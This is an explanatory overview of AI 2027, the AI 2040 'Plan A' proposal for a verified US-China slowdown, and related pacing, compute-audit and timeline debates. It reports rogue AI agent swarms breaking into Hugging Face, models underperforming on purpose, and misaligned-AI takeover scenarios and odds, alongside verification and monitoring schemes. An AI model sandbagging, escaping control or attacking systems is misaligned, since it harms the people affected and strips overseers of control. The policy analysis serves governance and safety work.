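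His main example is the biological attack in the race ending. He estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. The combined factor is 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses would make it difficult to release one unnoticed. These defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

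Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, since developers with capable AIs could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He suggests that people protect themselves against manipulation by using AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He says all this can work only if the leading AI does not control every local security force, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not dominate what people read and hear.

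AI 2027 does not meet the first condition in either ending. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. But in the story, the second-strongest AI makes a deal with the strongest, and both countries move their chips to a jointly designed successor. When the attack comes in the race ending, nobody has an independent AI to organise the defence. Buterin also admits that his arguments are stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, and his own timelines run past 2027.

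He is more persuasive about what the slowdown ending leaves unsolved. Its success depends on one country choosing to slow down at a critical moment, and everyone's survival then depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. Spreading capable AIs and defences more widely would make a mistaken safety case less catastrophic, but in the slowdown ending the government instead merges the leading American projects into one.

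### What Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for

OpenAI's published plans give some support to the authors' claim that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. In AI 2027, OpenBrain follows a 2023 plan by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. They proposed aligning an AI that could do alignment research, then using it to help align its successors. The Safer models follow the same pattern, with readable reasoning added.

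But the authors add in a footnote that most of these companies are arguably aiming for something more like the race ending, because they believe their AIs won't be misaligned in the first place. The authors base this on personal conversations with people at the leading companies, most of whom didn't think they would need to slow down at all. If the authors are right, the companies hope that AIs can align AIs, as in the slowdown ending, but don't plan to slow down.

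The companies' public position had changed by the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the employees were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down and to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, write in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. They connect this to months of cybersecurity scares and to incidents in which the companies lost control of their own AIs.

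Supporting the development of such tools doesn't commit a company to slowing down, but the endorsement fits poorly with the view that no slowdown will be necessary. In the slowdown ending, one company stops almost alone, loses its lead, and fails to get an agreement with China before the race resumes. The employees were instead asking governments to prepare the means for a shared slowdown in advance, which would make the outcome depend less on a last-minute committee vote.

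## What path do the authors say they would prefer?

The AI 2027 team also wants governments to prepare a slowdown. It published its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that lets each check how the other uses its AI chips. They later pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

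### A recommendation written as a story

Plan A has six named authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo contributed many of the central ideas and drafted much of the story. Dean led the verification research, Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the work and contributed several supplements. Scott Alexander rewrote some sections. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that he and the team left his name off partly so he could discuss the plan more freely.

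The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its *AI 2040* announcement, though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. The subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". The team recommends the government actions in the story and predicts their results, such as how fast the economy grows.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors decided that America would make only good choices. Every other country behaves as they think it really would, and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to.

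The authors chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a future in which they succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". Kokotajlo told Alexander that he also meant the plan as a minimum standard, so that anyone who proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining scheme should be able to explain where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

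### The four principles

The deal is mainly meant to give people time to learn how to tell whether an advanced AI is trustworthy and how to regulate superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to do either, and the authors expect both problems to take years. The deal bans rapid intelligence explosions, so AI improves every year but at a more ordinary pace. Without the deal, their story would reach superintelligence in 2030.

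Under "total research transparency", companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted, Kokotajlo said that safety research goes better when more people can see the work, and that transparency lets other countries tell whether a company is doing something dangerous. He said it also lets the public learn exactly which values a company is putting into its AIs, which makes it harder to give the AIs a secret loyalty.

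Companies would still keep their model weights private. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes the authors' two main reasons: if the weights were published, a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone could remove the safeguards against misuse.

The authors want AI to spread widely because they fear a world in which a few chief executives, or one president, control all the most capable AIs. They expect AI to spread mostly because the slower pace and the open research let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other jobs first and their own last. Instead they are starting with their own, which widens the gap between the AI they have and the AI the public has.

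The last principle, reversibility, deals with a problem that the other three create. The world keeps building data centres during the deal, so if the deal collapsed after some years, a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute and would go faster than the race the deal had stopped. The authors therefore want a collapse to return everyone roughly to where they started, which means destroying the data centres built during the deal. They also prefer progress to come from more compute rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

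### The deal and the chips

By 2028 in the story, AI is the biggest issue in the American election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the country's military budget. In 2029 the President proposes international cooperation, and China accepts. Its government has been worrying about unemployment, unrest and AIs that nobody controls, and because China is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it.

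*Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, describes this as an arms control deal at the most basic level. The two countries regulate advanced AI jointly, so neither has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Each still regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

The authors build the deal around chips because chips are much easier to control than software. Someone can send a program across a border in seconds, but training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are visible from space. A handful of factories make the chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones.

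In the first year, the main owners of data centres and their suppliers declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Hamamoto reports that declarations start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, at a cost of about $100 million. Within a year, the two countries have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, but each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for new training. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement.

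To control new chips, the United States and China tell designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check the factories. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments use sales records to trace most of the others. Alexander estimates that the two countries can trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, each side is confident by the end of the year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Satellite images later reveal about half of the chips missing from the sales records, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to people who declare the rest.

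The chips then go into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can see what the chips are doing. He estimates that the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

To make the build-up reversible, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". It threatens hardware instead of cities, and a country that broke the deal would lose its newest chips.

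A reader of the announcement objected that Mongolia's electricity grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts, roughly twice what one recent training run needed. The reply was that by then the world would have to build new power stations for AI anyway, and could build them in Mongolia.

### Why hidden chips limit how long the deal can last

Suppose China cheats as much as it can and hides 1.5% of its chips. A secret project with so few chips would advance slowly, but it could continue while everyone else paused. Astral Codex Ten gives the team's estimate that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, so the two countries have about that long to get what they want from the deal.

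One reader found this baffling. If the industry is about a year from superintelligence when the deal begins, why would a secret project need more than ten years to finish the job? An author answered that the project would have far less compute. In the story it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. (If China owned a sixth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its share would come to 500,000.)

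The industry's research therefore has 200 times as much compute as the secret project. How much that slows the project depends on how strongly compute affects progress. As a simple illustration (not the authors' own model), let the speed of progress be proportional to compute raised to a power *a*. If the industry needs one more year, the secret project needs 200ᵃ years.

| Value of *a* | Time the secret project needs |
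|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 8 years |
| 0.5 | about 14 years |
| 0.6 | about 24 years |
| 1 | 200 years |

With *a* at 0.5, a project that starts in 2030 finishes in 2044, about the date the baffled reader had worked out from the scenario. But a small change in *a* moves the finish date by many years, and nobody knows the true value of *a*.

The size of the hidden stock matters less, since cutting it by a third, from 1.5% to 1%, would only lengthen the 14 years to about 17. Outside help could have a larger effect. The secret project would need only seven years if published research did half of its remaining work. This is one reason the authors want to slow progress in algorithms, which anyone can copy. But another reader pointed out that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them might never finish.

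A secret AI is also less dangerous if everyone else has one that is just as good. A project with so few chips falls further behind while the public AIs are improving, but it can start to catch up once they stop. In this respect, a long pause is riskier than a slow advance.

Rodriguez and Cox write that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. This is hard to reconcile with a limit of a little over a decade, unless the two countries can rule out secret projects before one succeeds. The authors think the countries can, and by 2040 in the story, lie detectors and better monitoring have made everyone very confident that no such project exists. An indefinite pause would be much more dangerous if those tools didn't work.

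Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long:

- **Treaties break down.** The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States no longer have one in force. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- **Technology improves.** An AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city may one day need only a university's computers. Anyone could then hide enough chips to train it.
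- **Other dangers continue.** Delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent.

He thinks these would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

### From the shared limit to superintelligence

The deal can't safely last forever, so both countries try to use the time well. Training resumes in 2030 under a limit on how capable any AI may be. The two countries raise the limit together, at the same rate, as fast as they think is safe. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models, but in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use them.

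In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the two countries stop raising the limit. The authors chose this level because safety at first depends on containing the AIs, and they expect containment to work up to about that point but not for superintelligence. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, many times faster than people could.

Even during this slowdown, American output grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with about 3% in a normal year. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value that year and about 85% by 2035. The participating countries cap the production of robots and chips, partly because a country that grew much faster than its rival could soon overpower it.

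Most people lose their jobs, so the government sells permits for compute and robots and gives most of the money to American adults as a "citizen's dividend". In the version Hamamoto read in October 2026, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, after adjusting for inflation. In Alexander's launch article, it starts a year later at $25,000 and reaches $1.6 million. The authors say they are uncertain about such figures and confident only that AI will make governments extremely rich. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors don't think this is fair and call it a concession to political reality.

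In Plan A, alignment has become a science by 2038, and people are beginning to trust AIs by 2039. In 2040 governments give the AIs ultimate control over things like nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten says presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Humans could no longer shut down all the AIs, which makes the handover the only step in Plan A that nobody can reverse. It depends entirely on researchers having solved alignment by then.

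Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, mainly to complete the story. Alexander writes that if the trusted AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. The date in the title is therefore part of one example of how the plan could go rather than a deadline.

### The authors' odds and the alternatives

The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. In a supplement comparing the possible plans, five authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20%, but for the broader category of Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare, introducing a podcast with Kokotajlo, mentions that he had already changed his view of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

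Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The supplement describes plans the United States might follow instead. Lifland wrote it and estimated how well each plan would work if someone attempted it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of the five authors' estimates.

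| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to an AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
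| C+ | The United States gains time through domestic regulation and export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His 72% estimate implies a 28% chance of a takeover, almost twice Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe. Part of the gap may come from Lifland averaging over good and bad attempts at the plan.

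In Plan B, the government merges the main American AI projects into one under the President and attacks China's projects, first with hacking and later with physical sabotage. By 2031 the President is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war. The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. Done well, it could gain more time than Plan C, but it risks a war and could easily turn into sabotage with no slowdown.

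Plan S stops the development of more capable AI for at least a few years. It has no row in Lifland's comparison, although the authors take it more seriously than Plans B, C or D.

On these estimates, too, the best plan isn't the most likely route to a good outcome. If the midpoint of each range in the last column is used as the chance of that plan, and multiplied by Lifland's chance of avoiding a takeover under it, Plan D accounts for about 27% of the futures without a takeover and Plan A for about 18%. But moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost five points.

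That result depends on rough guesses about events that nobody has seen. The day after the launch, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Additional research for Plan A* that it still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, and it listed research that might show whether the plan was feasible or even desirable.

### Could cheaper algorithms defeat the plan?

Limits on data centres work only while dangerous AI needs them. A commenter on the announcement thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would require the researchers to publish that algorithm. The commenter wanted governments to restrict who may teach or publish advanced AI research, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons.

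One author was open to this if enough political will existed, but thought it would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. Another participant said that if only Chinese and American officials knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out.

The authors want to slow algorithmic research, and they hope that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to share them with competitors. But academics publish their best ideas for free, and companies have attracted good researchers by letting them do the same. A podcast host put this point to Romeo Dean, who found it compelling and said that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation rather than from transparency alone.

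That is a significant concession, because regulators would have to judge which ideas are too dangerous to use. In one commenter's scenario, an Indian company finds a training method that makes its AI subtly smarter, and publishes too little for others to be sure what it did. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. When a test later suggests that it makes AIs more deceptive, the President is busy with other things. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

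### Restricting chips, or stopping for longer

Many critics would rather control physical things, such as chips. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, had worked on the project for months but preferred to restrict the supply of chips tightly while letting algorithms improve. They thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. They called Plan A the best plan "written up in as detailed of a fashion", but not the best plan overall.

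The commenter with the Indian example went further and proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the agreement later failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, which would leave time for a new agreement. Under Plan A, they might instead have a vast stock of chips ready to use.

An author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried mainly about secret projects. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little, because everyone else would have excellent AI too. If the rest of the world had given up its chips, the same project might eventually produce the only superintelligence. The commenter answered that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would probably also find a secret project and bomb it.

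According to hardlyworking1, Larsen argues in a supplement that building more data centres under Plan A is worthwhile only if rapid progress has large benefits, verification is reliable, and both sides really would destroy the new chips if the deal failed. The third condition looks the least likely to hold, because nobody has ever tested such an arrangement and governments would have to destroy the chips during a crisis, when they would value them more than ever.

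The authors write that people should prefer Plan S, an indefinite halt, if they think an agreement would be stable and more capable AIs wouldn't help much with safety. People should prefer Plan A if they expect the agreement to break down and think such AIs would be safe and useful. The authors lean towards Plan A because even a good version of Plan S might collapse within about a decade and set off another race, though they admit that Plan S "might even be better".

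Others have worked out a halt in more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research until development can continue safely. People could keep using today's AI. Like Plan A, the agreement relies on verification because the two countries don't trust each other. The authors think the best versions of Plan S also plan for an eventual restart, so the two camps differ mostly over how early to resume and how capable AIs should become before researchers understand them.

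One reader suggested using the time gained by a halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. An author answered that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years, and that cleverer people might race faster, since many of those now racing are already very clever.

Some readers worry instead that AI might slow down by itself. One objected in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the plan would then delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander grants that if AI is heading only for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice of plan hardly matters.

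### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The terms that would attract China may be the ones that America would refuse. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Washington would find that hard to accept. But if the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Better verification can't solve this problem, because it only shows whether countries are keeping to the terms and doesn't help them agree on what the terms should be.

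The authors answer that Plan A would be better for almost everyone who fears losing control of AI or a few people controlling it, except those who would otherwise end up with the power. Kokotajlo also argues that the United States has more reason to hold back than it had with nuclear weapons. America's own missiles were never likely to attack it, and no president could have used them to become a dictator, but superintelligence makes both possible.

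This is a good reason for the American public to want a deal, but a weaker one for the people who would have to make the deal, since some of them expect to gain from the race. The authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, but their story doesn't show how a president overcomes it, because it is written on the assumption that America acts wisely.

One commenter found the same gap on the Chinese side. The authors explain why a deal would be good for China, but not why Xi Jinping and his circle would sign one that made citizens rich and reduced the leadership's power. The reply was that these leaders would be in greater danger if they lost the race to the United States. That would give them a reason to sign only if they believed it, though, and according to the same reply, Beijing still treats AI as just another important economic and military technology.

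Official talks have not gone far. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. By September 2026, Jewish World Review was reporting on an official dialogue, and OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for "voluntary slowdowns". Anthropic had said in June that slowing down would probably be good but a pause would be extremely difficult to enforce.

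The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes Plan A as half a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would watch each other's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions. Plan A's authors support this criticism in their own description. If one country dislikes another's research, they write, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

Kokotajlo doesn't think the two countries could settle everything in a treaty. He compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been near enemies and kept spying on each other, but their staffs were in constant contact about what each would do next. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together this closely. But the wartime allies already agreed on whom they were fighting, and Plan A would need both governments to become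 about as worried about AI as the allies were about their enemy.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* blog post thought that a US government willing to make a deal with China would probably also take over the AI companies. American leaders would have no reason to make the deal unless they believed that superintelligence was coming and was very dangerous, and leaders who believed that would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Lifland's team left nationalisation out of Plan A, which relies on many competing companies to keep power spread out, but a president frightened enough to sign the deal might not leave those companies independent.

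## What smaller steps do the authors support before any international deal?

Plan A needs two governments to agree, but its authors have also proposed measures that one government, or even one company, could take alone. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, set out the first of these in "4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development", an op-ed published in *TIME* in October 2024. AI 2027 links to it as a sample of its authors' policy views.

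Kokotajlo and Ball wanted companies to tell the public when a model still in development first shows a major new capability. They also wanted companies to publish their safety cases and the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that outsiders could criticise them. They supported legal protection for employees who report dangers. These measures would not limit what a company may build.

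The team's requests in 2025 were similar to those in the op-ed. In May it asked companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In September it called the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI "surprisingly thoughtful", but added that only the United States could prepare the world for AI as capable as people.

### Testing a policy by writing the story

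Later in October 2025, the team asked people to test their AI policy proposals through scenario scrutiny, in which the proposer writes out, step by step, what each company and government does once the policy is in force. This test later led the team to write Plan A as a story.

A hypothetical law requires a company to stop training any AI that fails a safety test. In March, a model fails. The company runs the test itself, so it blames a faulty question and tries again. A rival is two months behind and hasn't tested its model yet, so the company asks for an exemption. The agency deciding on the request has four specialists, who rely on the company's data. By May, training has resumed. The law's author can now see that the law needs outside testers, a rule for rivals and a better-staffed agency.

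One check is whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. A reader thought this made little sense with leaders like Trump, who may act on ego or whim. One of the authors replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that needing a major actor to go against its incentives counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out, and that the proposer can still argue that the actor probably will.

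Another reader asked who was supposed to act on this, since nobody on the blog ran a branch of government. Kokotajlo answered that the team's first priority was to be correct, its second was to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and "maybe third" was to reach powerful people.

### Regulating at home first

The team became much more specific in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually gained more than 1,300 signatures. The employees asked for slowdown tools but did not say what a slowdown should look like.

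Kokotajlo was already reconsidering the order of events in Plan A, where the deal with China comes before serious regulation in the United States. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox posted, which was recorded on 27 and 28 July, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too.

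His list of first steps included a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. He also wanted the government to track chips, protect whistleblowers, hire more AI experts, and either enforce its export controls or repeal them.

Several of these steps would make a later deal easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, recommends acting now to keep chips from ending up where future inspectors can't see them. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might suffice to check how a company uses its compute. Government experts would measure the newest models' capabilities, partly with secret tests, and look for models trained to do badly on purpose.

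One objection to American companies stopping is that China would win. One reader wrote that if AI is as dangerous as the authors fear, it is even more important for the West to develop it first. The team puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have no new American models to copy. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. Racing ahead might also give China the results sooner, because American companies are bad at protecting their models from foreign spies.

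Parrack (2026) puts more weight on chips in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AIs do more of the research, extra compute increasingly means extra researchers. But this advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and American companies didn't pool theirs.

Both answers support a temporary slowdown. The team thinks regulation at home can gain at most a year or so unless China joins in.

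### Four ways to slow the companies down

The August post defines pacing as delaying when AIs reach a given level of capability. It describes four options, which the team spent "the better part of a week" working out.

The simplest step is a temporary pause. Companies would use all their working compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. They could still prepare data beforehand and look for more efficient ways to run existing models.

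A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors with access to a company's internal systems would check the shares. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy data made by AI, so that a customer couldn't use a company's models to produce training data and sell it back.

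Safety research is hard to tell apart from other AI research, so the authors would make companies publish their safety research. A company that used this compute for ordinary research would then pay for the research but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The authors therefore suggest starting at about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

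Another option is to let companies use only older AIs for research, such as models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get new models before the companies used them to build the next ones. This rule would slow progress most if AIs were speeding up research a lot, so people who doubt that AIs will do so have less reason to oppose it. One reader worried that developers would learn too late how their newest models behave in real work, and that it would be hard to say when training had ended.

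The team considers a limit on risk the best option in principle, but the hardest to carry out well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe, and the government might allow 1% a month. The post compares that limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A limit of 1% a month can still allow a large total risk. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If the slowdown stretches those 18 months to 30, the chance rises to about 60%. Keeping it at 40% over 30 months would require a limit of roughly 0.57% a month. The monthly limit therefore has to fall as the slowdown gets longer to keep the total risk from rising.

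The authors admit that companies would pressure the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but the same for everyone.

### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm of about a thousand. He said companies that automate their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and that their human staff would depend on explanations written by AIs.

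Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, made two immediate recommendations. The first was for much more transparency. He said that there had been several rogue swarms, but that OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate only one and spend only six days on site.

His second recommendation was to move compute away from the race to automate AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their compute for research and development. Cutting that share to 10%, for example, would slow the race and free up chips for customers and safety work. He also told the senators they could check whether companies were keeping a promise to slow down by watching their progress towards automated research, which should visibly slow.

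Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was more interested in liability. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) quotes his rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", and reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

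Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage that a court can make them pay for, such as a break-in. It gives them much less reason to prevent an AI takeover, because there might be no courts afterward.

### Showing where the compute goes

A limit on research compute is useless if nobody can check it. In November, the team proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which each company would regularly report what it uses its chips for and an outside auditor would check the reports.

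Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI needs something like these disclosures. A company can break a ban on new training runs, or on using the latest models for research, by using chips that the auditor doesn't know about. A rule that only delays training has a further problem, because researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay. Companies could use all of these stockpiled algorithms, which Lifland calls a "software overhang", as soon as the delay ends, or China could steal them.

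Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the reports would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. People and AIs sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. A job that helps with both safety and capability counts as capability research. The company converts different chips to a common unit and counts idle chips separately.
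3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities.
4. The auditor checks the report.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company at first uses 66% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. After the change, it uses 20% for capability research and 51% for serving customers. The 66% includes compute for customer conversations that the company also trains on.

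The random sample would make large lies risky, because the larger a project is, the more likely the company is to have to describe it. If a tenth of the compute labelled harmless were really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the hidden share were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

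Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company might rent chips elsewhere or stretch the definition of safety research, and the authors concede that they can't define capability research precisely. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capability research might be using 21%.

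They would first put the reports in the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires companies to publish. Later, they would move the reports somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial filings.

The team has suggested different shares on different occasions, and most of them were examples:

| Occasion in 2026 | Serving customers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, July | 80% | 20% for all research and development |
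| Blog post, August | at least 70% | at least 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities |
| Senate testimony, September | no figure | 10% for AI research and development |
| Reallocation proposal, November | no fixed share | at most 15% for capabilities |

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to put Plan A or a longer halt in place.

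Gan (2026), an economist, has questioned how much a cut in capability research adds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator who can take compute for safety research either from capability research or from customers. In one case, racing ahead has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%, and the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers it by no more than one further percentage point. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new level of capability, whereas Larsen and Dean want to delay capability progress to give governments time to act. The result is therefore only a limited objection to their plan.

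OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different limit in November, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models with a perplexity below a certain level until people could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this good but not as good as other proposals, partly because companies could game it. They point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. A model that predicted that letter badly would have a higher perplexity without being much less useful.

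### How soon the measures would have to start

The team's forecasts changed abruptly in November. In April, the AI Futures Project had reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. A company reaches the automated coder milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

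METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

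In August, the whole team agreed that strict limits should begin by the time the automated coder arrives, but members disagreed about whether to impose them at once. By November, Lifland was writing that companies should begin "as soon as possible". The new forecast also leaves less time for diplomacy. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise happen in 2027, a one-year delay moves it only to 2028, a year before the deal in Plan A.

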